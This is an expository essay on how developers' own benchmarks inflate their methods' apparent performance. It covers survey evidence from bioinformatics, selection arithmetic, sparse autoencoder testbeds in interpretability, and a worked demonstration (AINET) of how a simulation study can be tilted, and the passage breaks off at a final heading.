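# When the developers of a method also build the benchmark that judges it: evidence from computational biology, statistics and AI interpretability

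## How a developer's own test can favour the developer's method

Researchers in statistics, computational biology and machine learning spend much of their time inventing methods. A method is a procedure that takes in data and returns an estimate, a prediction, a grouping or an explanation. Many tasks now have more methods than any user could try. In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) counted almost 400 for single-cell RNA sequencing, a technique that measures which genes are active in individual cells. To choose among methods, researchers run several on the same data and compare the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of data, tasks and scores for making this comparison. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* uses nearly the same definition.

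A developer is a person or group that proposed one of the methods in a comparison. Developers usually publish a comparison along with their method, since readers and referees want evidence that it improves on existing methods. The team with the most to gain from a good result therefore chooses the data, the competing methods and the performance measures, and its preferences can affect each choice. Some computational biologists call this the self-assessment trap. In AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, developers often build the test data as well.

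### The parts of a comparison

Suppose a team is testing its new method for finding genes whose activity differs between tumours and healthy tissue. In *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Sauer (2025) describes the decisions such a team faces. The team chooses the rival methods and how to run each one. Most methods have settings, which the team can leave at the software's defaults, choose from experience or tune with an automatic search. The team also decides how to clean the data beforehand and how much computing time each method gets.

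The team also needs data. With real tissue samples, usually nobody knows which genes truly differ. To simulate data, the team writes a data-generating process, the rules a program follows to produce the data: how many genes there are, what share of them differ, how strongly they differ, and how much noise there is. The team then has the ground truth, the right answer against which it scores each method's output. Laboratories can sometimes get a ground truth from real material too, for instance by adding known amounts of synthetic RNA to a sample. A testbed is a model or dataset built so that the right answer is known.

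The team then chooses scores, such as the share of truly differing genes that a method finds, the number of false alarms or the running time. With six methods, ten data-generating processes, a hundred datasets from each process and three scores, the team has 18,000 numbers to turn into a ranking. It can average them, or rank the methods within each dataset and count wins, and these approaches can produce different rankings. When a run crashes, the team can drop the dataset, give the failed method the worst score or run it again with other settings.

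Methodologists call these open choices researcher degrees of freedom, a term they took from psychology. Sauer adds two that are easy to overlook, the random seed and the research question. The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and a different seed can give a different result. Authors can also narrow the research question after seeing the results, until it covers only the cases where their method did well.

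These choices can greatly change a method's rank. In one of the thesis's studies, Sauer and co-authors re-analysed an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival from molecular data. They used all 288 combinations of four choices: the datasets, the score, the treatment of missing results and the way of ranking. Almost any method could reach almost any rank. Most people would not search through 288 combinations, but most methods could still reach a favourable rank when the team varied only one choice at a time.

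### How optimistic bias arises

Sauer defines optimistic bias as a systematic shift of a study's conclusions towards what its authors hope for, compared with what neutral researchers would have found on the same question. By this definition, developers' comparisons can be optimistically biased even when their new method is the best available, if the comparisons overstate its lead.

The risk arises when researchers want a particular result and can choose how the test is run. Developers want their method to do well because they have put months or years into it, and because a paper that reports a failure is hard to publish. In *On the necessity and design of studies comparing statistical methods*, Boulesteix, Binder and colleagues (2018) changed "publish or perish" to "propose new methods or perish". Sauer cites a rare admission of this pressure. In a 2023 preprint about a gene-analysis method,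 Makino and colleagues explained that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version no longer contains the remark.

By contrast, a neutral comparison study is devoted to comparing existing methods, and its authors developed none of them and are reasonably impartial. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) introduced the idea and also called for methods, data and scores to be chosen on rational grounds. Full neutrality is probably out of reach, because someone who has used one family of methods for a decade will have views about it.

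In Sauer's account, a preference for one method biases a comparison through two further steps, leakage and selective reporting. In machine learning, leakage means that information from the test data has reached a model during its development, which makes the test result too good. In a comparison of methods, it means that researchers' knowledge of which choices favour their preferred method influences those choices. Selective reporting then hides this influence. The term usually refers to leaving out some results, but Sauer also applies it to presenting a choice as purely practical when the researchers expected it to help their method. This extension seems right, because readers who know about the bias can allow for it. Disclosure keeps them from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it cannot supply the evidence that a fairer design would have produced.

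Developers can favour their own method without being dishonest, because people tend to settle ambiguous questions in the direction they hope for and to believe they had good reasons. Debugging is perhaps the clearest example. Boulesteix and colleagues observed in 2013 that researchers tend to accept a rival method's poor results even when a programming error caused them, but look for the error when their own method does badly. Even if every repair they make is correct, the comparison is unfair because the rival's bugs remain. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) compared this to a clinical trial in which the staff take better care of one group of patients. They proposed blinding, as in medical trials, by hiding the ground truth from those who run the methods, or the methods' names from those who analyse the scores.

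Tuning can favour the developer's method in the same way. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and developers of new optimizers regularly report that theirs trains a model much faster than the standard one, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers after a fair search over the settings of each, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. On the largest models in the study, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Some earlier comparisons had also stopped too early in training, when the ranking could still change. Such gaps don't always indicate bias, because developers may know better than outsiders how to run their own method.

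### Choices made before and after the results

Developers can bias a comparison in favour of their own method either before they produce any results or after they see them. The timing affects which biases a reader can detect and which a rule can prevent.

Excluding datasets after seeing the results is a familiar way for a test to favour the developers' method. For example, a new method does badly on one dataset, and its developers notice that the dataset has some unusual property and exclude it. That property may explain the poor result, but the developers had not named it as a reason for exclusion beforehand, and they did not look for unusual properties in the datasets where the method did well. Publishing a full plan in advance largely prevents this, provided the developers report every departure from it.

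A plan cannot correct a study design that favours the method from the start. Suppose a new gene-finding method assumes that measurement noise follows a bell curve, while an older rival makes no such assumption. The developers then simulate data with bell-curve noise. Even if they fix the design before seeing any results and report everything, their method has an advantage that it may lose on data from real tissue. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (Boulesteix, 2015) warns against limiting simulations to data that correspond exactly to the new method's assumptions. Sauer mentions an extreme case, in which researchers generate the data with the favoured method itself. Boulesteix and colleagues speculated in 2018 that developers who prove theorems about their method also tend to choose assumptions that suit it.

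It is not necessarily wrong to test a method where one expects it to do well. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl is Sauer's earlier name), considered the practice acceptable as long as researchers say clearly what they are doing. A method for a special kind of data should be tested on that kind of data, but the result misleads readers if they take it as a general one.

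Nießl and colleagues also described the reverse process, in which developers adjust the method to suit a fixed test. Repeatedly revising a method after checking its scores is ordinary development work. But if developers then publish scores on the same datasets, they have fitted the method to the test, like a student who practised on the actual exam paper. Readers usually cannot tell from the finished article whether this happened.

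A test can also be bad without favouring any method. Sauer distinguishes this from optimistic bias, and gives the example of simulations far simpler than the real data they should represent. Weber and colleagues described a mild case from FlowCAP-II, a community challenge for software that analyses measurements of individual cells. Several algorithms scored perfectly on two of its datasets and none did well on a third, so those datasets could not separate the good methods from the rest. The two faults can overlap. If a simulation is simple in just the way that the new method assumes, it is both unrealistic and biased towards that method, and the fact that all simulations simplify does not excuse the bias.

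### The best of ten designs

A small calculation shows how much a developer can favour a method by selecting among test designs after seeing the results. Suppose a developer compares two equally good methods, scored from 0 to 1, under ten independent designs, each with its own data and settings. Across designs, the difference in score (new method minus rival) follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02.

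The new method is as likely to lose a given design as to win it, so the chance that it loses all ten is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. With probability 99.9%, then, at least one design favours it. If the developer reports only the most favourable design, the expected lead is the standard deviation times the expected largest of ten standard normal draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula, which for the largest of $n$ draws becomes

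$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $x$. For ten draws, a table from the University of Washington puts it at 1.539. The expected lead is therefore 1.539 × 0.02, or about 0.031: three percentage points of accuracy for a method that is no better than its rival.

Trying fewer than ten designs can still produce a good part of this lead. Choosing the better of two gives an expected lead of 0.011, and choosing the best of five gives 0.023. With milder selection, such as dropping only the worst of the ten designs and averaging the other nine, the expected lead is about 0.003.

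Real designs are rarely independent. One team's ten designs will share some datasets, the same rival, perhaps the same simulator, and this weakens the effect. To see why, write each difference as a shared part plus a part of its own, as *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) does for equally correlated variables:

$$D_i = 0.02\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i\right).$$

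Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two designs, $Z$ is the same for all ten, and each design has its own $E_i$. Because $Z$ raises or lowers all ten results together, a developer choosing among them can gain only from differences in $E_i$. The expected lead is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which reduces it from 0.031 to 0.022 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 0.010 at 0.9. The chance that at least one design favours the new method also falls, to 10 in 11 at a correlation of 0.5.

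This offers only limited reassurance, because the calculation assumes that the shared part averages out to zero. If all ten designs come from a simulator that matches the new method's assumptions, the average difference might already be 0.03. The developer could then report all ten designs and still show a lead of about 0.03. Adding a hundred more designs from the same simulator would only make that lead look more reliable.

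### Interpretability methods and why they need testbeds

An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out what a neural network represents or how it computes its output. When a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers want to read from these numbers which features are present. A feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as that the text is in French. A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present.

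A layer with 768 numbers can have only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a model probably uses far more features than that. It can store them by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features fit into a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart. But when one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, although those features are absent. Superposition works tolerably as long as few features are present at once, but it makes the activations hard to interpret.

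A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions, which its users hope will match meaningful features. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, an activation $a$ goes through two steps:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

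The first step turns the activation into a list $f$ of strengths, most of them zero; $\sigma$ is a function that, in the simplest version, sets negative values to zero. The second step multiplies each strength by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up to give $\hat a$, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small:

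$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as more of the strengths differ from zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. Developers often add another term so that no direction goes unused.

This quantity does not measure whether an SAE has found the true features. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with directions that mean little, and researchers cannot check those directions against the true features of a real language model because nobody knows what those features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a key challenge for improving SAEs. Researchers have indirect tests for real models, but scores on a widely used set of them vary so much between runs that researchers cannot distinguish small improvements from noise.

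Hence the testbeds. A researcher invents a set of feature directions, mixes them into artificial activations and trains the SAE on these. Feature recovery is then how closely the directions that a method finds match the features planted in the testbed. One common score pairs each direction $w_j$ found by the SAE with at most one planted direction $d_i$, chooses the pairing with the best total match, and averages the overlap:

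$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i\rvert,$$

where $L$ is the number of directions in the SAE, $N$ the number of planted features, and all directions have length 1. A score of 1 means a perfect match for every pair. Even here there is a choice with consequences. An SAE with 4,096 directions, run on a testbed with 16,384 features, can score a perfect 1 while it misses three quarters of what the researcher planted.

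The developer's larger choice is which features to plant in the test data. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, nearly all work on new SAE designs includes experiments on synthetic data, often with a set-up made for that one paper and sometimes with fewer than ten independent features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design carries implicit assumptions about how concepts are organised in the data, and that its success depends on whether the data fit them. For example, an SAE that always keeps exactly $k$ strengths should do well on a testbed where every activation contains exactly $k$ features. This is the bell-curve problem again, but it is harder to settle in interpretability because nobody can compare the planted features with a real model's true ones.

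It can be hard to judge whether a developer's own test is fair. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) introduces a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for image models, built on the assumption that a concept in one patch of an image is likely to continue into neighbouring patches. The developers tested it on existing synthetic benchmarks to which they added this kind of spatial structure. Their SAE recovered the planted concepts better than a standard SAE, though it reconstructed the activations less well. The developers made the data depart from the method's exact assumptions, and they justified the added structure with observations of real image models. Even so, a standard SAE cannot use that structure. The result is good evidence that the new design helps when concepts spread across neighbouring patches, but how much it helps on a real image model depends on how closely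 that model's concepts resemble the planted ones.

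## Surveys of how often authors report that their own method wins

*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 papers in which authors tested their own method, and counted how often that method won. No paper reported that its authors' method was good but not the best.

Norel and colleagues, who named the trap, write that authors are forced into it. Referees and some journals, including *Bioinformatics* and *Nucleic Acids Research*, required a comparison with existing methods, so authors had to be "judge, jury and executioner" of their own work.

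Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two scores. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues took this as evidence of selective reporting, in which authors show the niche where their method is superior. They thought some authors did this inadvertently and others hid information.

The drop in clean wins is weaker evidence than it looks, because clean wins would become rarer with more scores even if every author reported every result. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of coming first on any one score, and the scores are independent. It would come first on both scores 64% of the time if there were two, and on all of them 33% of the time if there were five.

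The absence of runners-up is harder to explain, but it doesn't prove bias either. If each new method improved on the last, every paper introducing one could truthfully report a win, just as everyone who sets a world record in the 100 metres has run faster than everyone before them.

That defence fails when several developers all claim first place. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a blog post named after the paper, describes a series of talks at a genome informatics meeting about programs for short-read alignment, or finding where short fragments of DNA belong in a genome. Every speaker showed a table that ranked their own program first and an existing program, Bowtie, second. They could not all have the best program on a common test, though each might have had the best one for some special kind of data. The blogger, who was sitting next to Bowtie's developer, concluded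 that Bowtie was the best. This is only an anecdote, but the reasoning is good, because the speakers had a stake in who came first and much less of one in who came second.

### Classification and survival prediction

Boulesteix and colleagues included a larger survey in their 2013 plea for neutral comparison studies. It covered supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as types of tumour. They selected 59 articles on this topic by title from about 5,100 published between 2010 and 2012 in seven journals of bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. Of the 59, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Among those 55, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

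None of the 43 papers concluded that the new method was worse than existing methods. Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the conclusions into three groups of similar size. The first, slightly larger than the others, claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. The second found it about as accurate as existing methods but faster, or better in some special cases. The third reported only that it performed similarly. Many papers therefore claimed less than a general improvement in accuracy, which is a milder pattern than the one Norel and colleagues described.

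Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, 5 named no clear winner. The contrast with the 43 papers that introduced a new method is partly due to the definitions, because Boulesteix and colleagues put a paper in one of the three "winner" groups even if its new method only matched the others. They acknowledged that their sorting was subjective. They also chose journals and a topic they knew well instead of drawing a random sample.

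Their survey also found that papers introducing a method and papers only comparing methods used similar numbers of datasets, rival methods and accuracy scores. Using only one or two scores therefore seems to have been common across the field rather than a tactic of developers, although developers could still pick the scores that suited them. Most of the new-method papers also presented several variants of the method, which gave developers more chances of a good result.

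Smith, Sweeting and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies*, looked at a narrower topic, predicting how long it will be until a patient dies, relapses or has some other event. Their search found ten medical articles from 2000 to 2020 that used simulated data to compare statistical and machine-learning methods for this task. In six, the authors evaluated a method of their own and almost always described it as at least as good as the others, but six papers are too few for a useful percentage.

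Small leads in simulation studies can also be due to chance, because a simulation uses a limited number of artificial datasets and a fresh set would give slightly different scores. According to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), authors rarely report this uncertainty, so readers often cannot tell whether a narrow win would recur in a second run.

These surveys show how often authors report that their method did well, but none has a comparison figure for how often it would have done well if someone else had run the test.

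### The same two methods in later papers

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) used existing papers to measure how often authors report that their own method wins. They studied methods for preparing data on DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which affects how active genes are. A widely used array, the HumanMethylation450K BeadChip, measures methylation at about 450,000 places in the genome. Its raw readings contain technical variation unrelated to biology, so researchers process them before the analysis, and the choice of method can strongly affect the results. Developers had proposed dozens of such methods within a few years and compared them many times.

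In this design, one team introduces method B and compares it with an existing method A in the same paper. This team wants B to win. Later a second team introduces method C and compares it with both A and B. The second team wants C to win, but it developed neither A nor B and has no obvious reason to care which of them ranks higher. Its paper therefore includes a neutral comparison of A and B. Buchka and colleagues also used later studies that introduced no method.

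They looked at the same two methods in both kinds of paper, so each pair serves as its own control. If newer methods are usually better, B should tend to beat A in the second team's paper as well as in the first team's. Real progress can therefore explain why newer methods win more than half the time, but it can't explain why they win more often in the papers that introduce them.

Buchka and colleagues found 27 relevant papers. Their first analysis counted each paper's overall ranking as one result, left out any part of a paper that tested only some of its methods, and covered 19 pairs. Many papers also contained several substudies, smaller comparisons that each looked at a different aspect of the methods. The second analysis counted every substudy separately, including those that tested only some of the methods, and covered 28 pairs. A tie counted as half a win.

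| What counts as one result | Pairs | Newer method's wins in the paper introducing it | Newer method's wins in neutral papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole paper | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| A substudy | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer method's win rate was 30 percentage points lower in neutral papers than in the papers that introduced it, or 22 points lower when counted by substudy. Developers reported that their new method failed to win in about one in six of their own substudies, but these results rarely kept it from ranking above the older method in the paper overall.

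Newer methods still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, which Buchka and colleagues took as a sign of real progress. The share would probably be lower across all new methods, because the survey included a pair only if some later team thought both methods worth testing. Methods that everyone ignored after publication are therefore missing.

### How far to trust the drop

The person who extracted the results knew which papers were introducing a method and expected those papers to be too favourable. Some results appeared only in hard-to-read graphs, and this expectation could have affected how the extractor read unclear cases. Boulesteix, who co-wrote the survey, also had a prior view, having argued for neutral comparisons in 2013. But misreadings are unlikely to explain the whole drop. To bring the neutral rate up to 94.7%, the extractor would have had to undercount the newer methods'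 wins by about 23 out of 77.

The later papers may not be fully neutral either. The developers of C want to beat both A and B, and if B is the stronger rival, they have more reason to be careless with it. In 2013, Boulesteix and colleagues considered extracting neutral comparisons from new-method papers, and warned that authors probably give the competing methods less attention than a neutral study would. Even without favouritism, running A and B badly makes their order partly random, which pulls the newer method's win rate towards 50%. Some of the drop from 94.7% to 64.3% could come from this.

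Buchka and colleagues recorded which method won but not by how much, so their count can exaggerate a change or hide one. If method B leads method A by a tenth of a percentage point in one paper and trails by a tenth in the next, the result is counted as a complete reversal, although the two methods performed almost equally in both. A lead that shrinks from ten points to one is still counted as a confirmed win. The 30-point drop in the win rate is therefore a poor guide to how much developers overstate the size of a lead.

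The control is also inexact because the neutral percentage pools all the comparisons. Each pair had about four neutral comparisons on average, but pairs with more of them count for more. Suppose the newer method in one pair wins both of its two neutral comparisons, while the newer method in another pair loses all eight. The average over the two pairs is 50%, but the pooled rate is 20%. In the introducing papers, each of the 19 pairs counts once, so a few heavily tested pairs could widen or narrow the drop.

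Nobody can put a proper margin of error on these percentages. Buchka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because the comparisons depend on one another. As a rough illustration, suppose newer methods had a 64.3% chance of winning in every paper, whoever wrote it. With 19 independent comparisons, developers would report 18 or more wins only about once in 380 surveys. But a paper introducing one method may compare it with several older ones on the same data, and data that suit the new method will tend to help it against all of them. If the 19 comparisons carried only as much information as six independent ones, six wins out of six would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The 667 neutral substudies also come in clusters, many from the same paper, so they carry less information than 667 independent ones would.

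For these reasons, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. However, both analyses show it, and its direction agrees with the earlier surveys. I would be surprised if the counting alone produced it, but the counts don't show who caused it.

### What selection by journals would do

If only winning methods were published, their leads would shrink on re-testing even if every author were impartial. Boulesteix and colleagues illustrated this in 2013 with ten imaginary teams that all have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees a clear advantage by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method to its data until an advantage appears. Both publish, and readers see two papers that agree. A neutral re-test would not reproduce either advantage, although only the tenth team did anything to favour its method.

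A small model shows how much of the drop teams like the ninth could produce. Suppose that new methods are on average no better than old ones, but that their true leads vary from project to project, following a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. An honest test measures the true lead plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, which covers both random noise and the luck of which datasets the team used. A neutral re-test measures the same true lead with a fresh, independent error. The correlation between the two measured leads is then

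$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Now let journals publish a method only if it wins its first test. By a standard result for two correlated normal variables, the chance that a published method also wins the re-test is

$$P(\text{wins again}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

If the first result is all luck, $r$ is 0 and the chance that the method wins again is 50%. If luck has no effect, $r$ is 1 and the method always wins again. At $r = 0.43$ the chance is about 64%, which is the neutral rate Buchka and colleagues found. In this imaginary literature, every introducing paper reports a win, neutral papers confirm fewer than two thirds of those wins, and the average lead shrinks to 43% of its published size, even though no author has done anything wrong.

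For the model to hold, half of all projects must fail and stay unpublished. This is plausible, since Boulesteix and colleagues wrote that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more disappointing ideas than successful ones.

Developers' biased choices could produce the same win rates even if journals published everything. Suppose journals did, and that measured leads had the same spread in neutral papers as in developers' papers. The neutral win rate of 64.3% would then correspond to an average lead of 0.37 standard deviations, and the developers' rate of 94.7% to a lead of 1.62. Developers' choices would have to add the difference, about 1.25 standard deviations. Selective publication and biased choices probably both contribute, but we cannot tell from the win rates alone how much each does.

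Recording the sizes of the leads would help only in part. Kasy (2021) describes a way to detect selection from systematic replications, in which researchers repeat earlier studies. Without selection, the original and repeated estimates should be distributed symmetrically, so a lead should fall from five points to one about as often as it rises from one to five. A surplus of falling leads would point to selection, but that selection could come from researchers leaving out results or from journals rejecting papers. The neutral papers on methylation were not exact repeats, since they often used differently prepared data or other versions of the software. A method can also do worse because its new users know it less well or apply it to a different kind of data, explanations that Sauer and co-authors later examined.

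The remedy depends on the cause. If journals cause most of the drop, they could reduce it by publishing methods that did not win or, as Boulesteix and colleagues suggested, by publishing failed ideas as part of large comparison studies. If developers' own choices cause it, papers published this way would still contain unfair tests. To measure the effect of these choices separately, researchers have to follow a single method through its development and record the results that would normally stay unpublished.

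## AINET: an invented method made to look superior

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) invented a prediction method that they expected to be no better than an existing one. They wrote a plan for testing it and carried the plan out, then changed the test step by step until the method looked superior. They reported these steps, which developers normally leave out, so readers can see what each one contributed.

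Their subject was the simulation study, which compares methods on artificial data. In a literature review summarised by Pawel and Siepe (2025), 186 of 200 articles in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* contained one, as did 104 of 115 in *Statistics in Medicine*. Researchers can change a simulation's conditions and rerun it with almost no effort.

### How AINET works

Pawel and colleagues called their method the adaptive importance elastic net, or AINET. It uses variables such as age and blood pressure to predict whether a patient will have some event, such as a complication after surgery.

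The starting point is logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. When there are many variables and few patients with the event, logistic regression tends to fit chance patterns and then predicts badly for new patients. The elastic net is a form of logistic regression that counters this with a penalty on large coefficients. AINET keeps the penalty but gives each variable its own weight $w_j$. It looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_p$ that maximise

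$$\ell(\beta_0,\beta)-\lambda\left(\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\lvert\beta_j\rvert+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\beta_j^2\right).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how well the coefficients fit the data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute values push small coefficients to exactly zero, which drops those variables from the prediction. The squares shrink all coefficients, and $\alpha$ sets the mixture of the two. With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary elastic net. (Pawel and colleagues print a plus sign before $\lambda$, but a penalty must lower the quantity that the method maximises.)

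The weights come from a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. A forest also gives each variable an importance score, roughly how much the trees gain by splitting patients on that variable. AINET converts these scores into weights:

$$w_j = 1-\left(\frac{\text{IMP}_j}{\sum_{k}\text{IMP}_k}\right)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma = 1$ throughout the study. A variable with a fifth of the total importance gets a weight of 0.8, while one that the forest found useless gets a weight of 1 and the full penalty.

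Simple arithmetic suggests that the weighting will change little, although it sounds reasonable, as Pawel and colleagues intended. The importance shares add up to 1, so the weights of $p$ variables add up to $p-1$. With 100 variables, the average weight is 0.99. Most weights are therefore close to 1, and AINET is close to an ordinary elastic net. Lowering all the weights by the same factor would make no difference either, because the software tunes $\lambda$ to the data.

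### The planned comparison

Pawel and colleagues preregistered the comparison by publishing a time-stamped plan before running it. They based the data-generating process on typical medical prediction problems and other researchers' simulations. They calculated each patient's probability of the event from a logistic regression formula with randomly drawn coefficients, so every variable had some effect.

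They varied the number of patients (100 to 5,000), the correlation between variables (0 to 0.95), the baseline probability of the event (1% to 10%) and the number of events per variable (0.5 to 20). They calculated events per variable by multiplying the number of patients by the baseline probability and dividing by the number of variables. For example, 1,000 patients at 5% make 50 events, so 0.5 events per variable means 100 variables. After removing unreasonable combinations, they had 128 conditions. They planned 2,000 repetitions of each and tested every fitted model on 10,000 new patients.

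AINET had four rivals: logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, an established method that also weights the penalty but takes its weights from a preliminary regression. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of test patients, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the event and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

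AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net in all conditions. Logistic regression beat it in most of them, which is unsurprising because the data followed a logistic model. AINET did better than logistic regression when there were 100 patients, a baseline probability of at least 5% and at most one event per variable, but the elastic net had the same advantage in those conditions. AINET's results against the random forest were mixed. Only the adaptive elastic net did worse than AINET in almost all conditions.

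Even this planned study produced some results that flattered AINET. Pawel and colleagues also computed a scaled Brier score, which adjusts for how common the event is in the test data. In some conditions with few patients and rare events, AINET did better than logistic regression and the random forest on the scaled score but worse on the ordinary one. The two scores always rank methods in the same order on a single test dataset, so the reversal must come from averaging over datasets. Pawel and colleagues advised caution about these conditions, but a developer who wanted AINET to win could have made the scaled score the main one.

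### Turning a tie into a win

Pawel and colleagues first changed the data-generating process by adding a non-linear effect and sparse conditions, in which only a few variables affected the outcome. AINET now beat logistic regression in sparse conditions with a non-linear effect and few events per variable. In the other conditions, it was no worse than its rivals.

However, AINET still performed little or no better than the elastic net. This makes sense because the new data were sparse, which favours any method whose penalty sets coefficients to zero, with or without AINET's weights.

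They therefore removed the elastic net from the comparison. They also offered a justification that a paper might give: the remaining rivals included a less flexible method (logistic regression), a more flexible one (the random forest) and a comparably flexible one (the adaptive elastic net). The adaptive elastic net was the rival that AINET had already beaten in the planned study, so the selection was less balanced than it sounds. Without the elastic net, readers would credit AINET's weights with an advantage that came from the ordinary penalty.

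AINET still did not outperform the other methods in some conditions, so Pawel and colleagues reported only the conditions with few events per variable. A developer could defend this choice by pointing out that journals want short papers, or by presenting AINET as a method for data with many variables and few patients.

AINET's leads were small in absolute terms. For a subset of conditions, with a correlation of 0.95 and a baseline probability of 5%, Pawel and colleagues plotted the differences on an axis from −0.03 (AINET better) to 0.01 (AINET worse). The planned study contained larger gaps. At a correlation of 0.3, the axis in the supplement extends to −0.12, although none of the large gaps was between AINET and the elastic net. The manipulations mattered mainly because they removed the evidence that AINET added nothing to the method it was built on.

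More repetitions would only have narrowed the error bars around a misleading comparison. Like extra designs from a biased simulator, they would not have exposed the problem.

### What a referee could detect

A referee would be most likely to notice that the elastic net was missing. AINET is an elastic net with added weights, so anyone who knows the field should ask for a comparison with the ordinary elastic net. That comparison would undo most of the apparent success, because AINET had at best a minor lead over the elastic net even on the altered data. The deception therefore works only if the referee is careless or accepts the adaptive elastic net as a substitute.

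It is harder for a referee to object to the missing conditions. The referee can see that the paper covers only data with few events per variable and can ask for other conditions, but the developer has a plausible reason for the restriction. The referee cannot tell from the paper that the developer ran those conditions and left them out.

The change to the data-generating process is very hard for a referee to spot, because many medical datasets probably do contain irrelevant variables and non-linear effects, and the new data look at least as sensible as the old. The referee would need the original plan to discover that the developer added these features after a disappointing result. The plan would also be needed to detect a switch from one score to another, which Pawel and colleagues give as an example of something reviewers cannot know without a preregistered protocol. Shared code would reveal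 such changes only if it included the abandoned versions.

### Questionable practices by stage

Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices in the design, execution and reporting of simulation studies. The AINET demonstration used only a few of them.

In most of the design practices, researchers fail to settle the researcher degrees of freedom in advance. They may leave open the study's purpose or the quantity the methods should estimate, as well as the data, rival methods, settings, scores and treatment of failed runs. They may also choose the number of repetitions without justification.

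These gaps let researchers change the aim, the data, the competing methods, the tuning or the score until their preferred method wins. Pawel and colleagues regard such changes as a normal part of finding out how a method works, and object mainly when researchers report only the favourable versions. They are stricter about changing the treatment of failed runs, the number of repetitions or the random seed to get a better result. For instance, researchers who add repetitions until a lead becomes statistically significant will find false leads too often. Starting again with more repetitions but the same seed does not solve this, because the program first generates the same data as before.

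The more repetitions a study has, the less a developer can gain from choosing the seed. Suppose that two methods are equally good and that the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.02 across repetitions. A developer who tries ten seeds and keeps the best can expect a lead of about 0.010 with 10 repetitions per study, but only about 0.0007 with 2,000. Seed selection is therefore mostly a danger for slow methods that researchers can run only a few times.

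The reporting practices conceal the others. Researchers may report results selectively, present a later decision as part of the original plan, or omit the simulation's margin of error, the code, or details others would need to repeat the study. Pawel and colleagues consider a practice more serious when researchers combine it with a related one. For example, changing the data-generating process is much less harmful if the paper reports the results for both versions.

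### Tuning the method to the data

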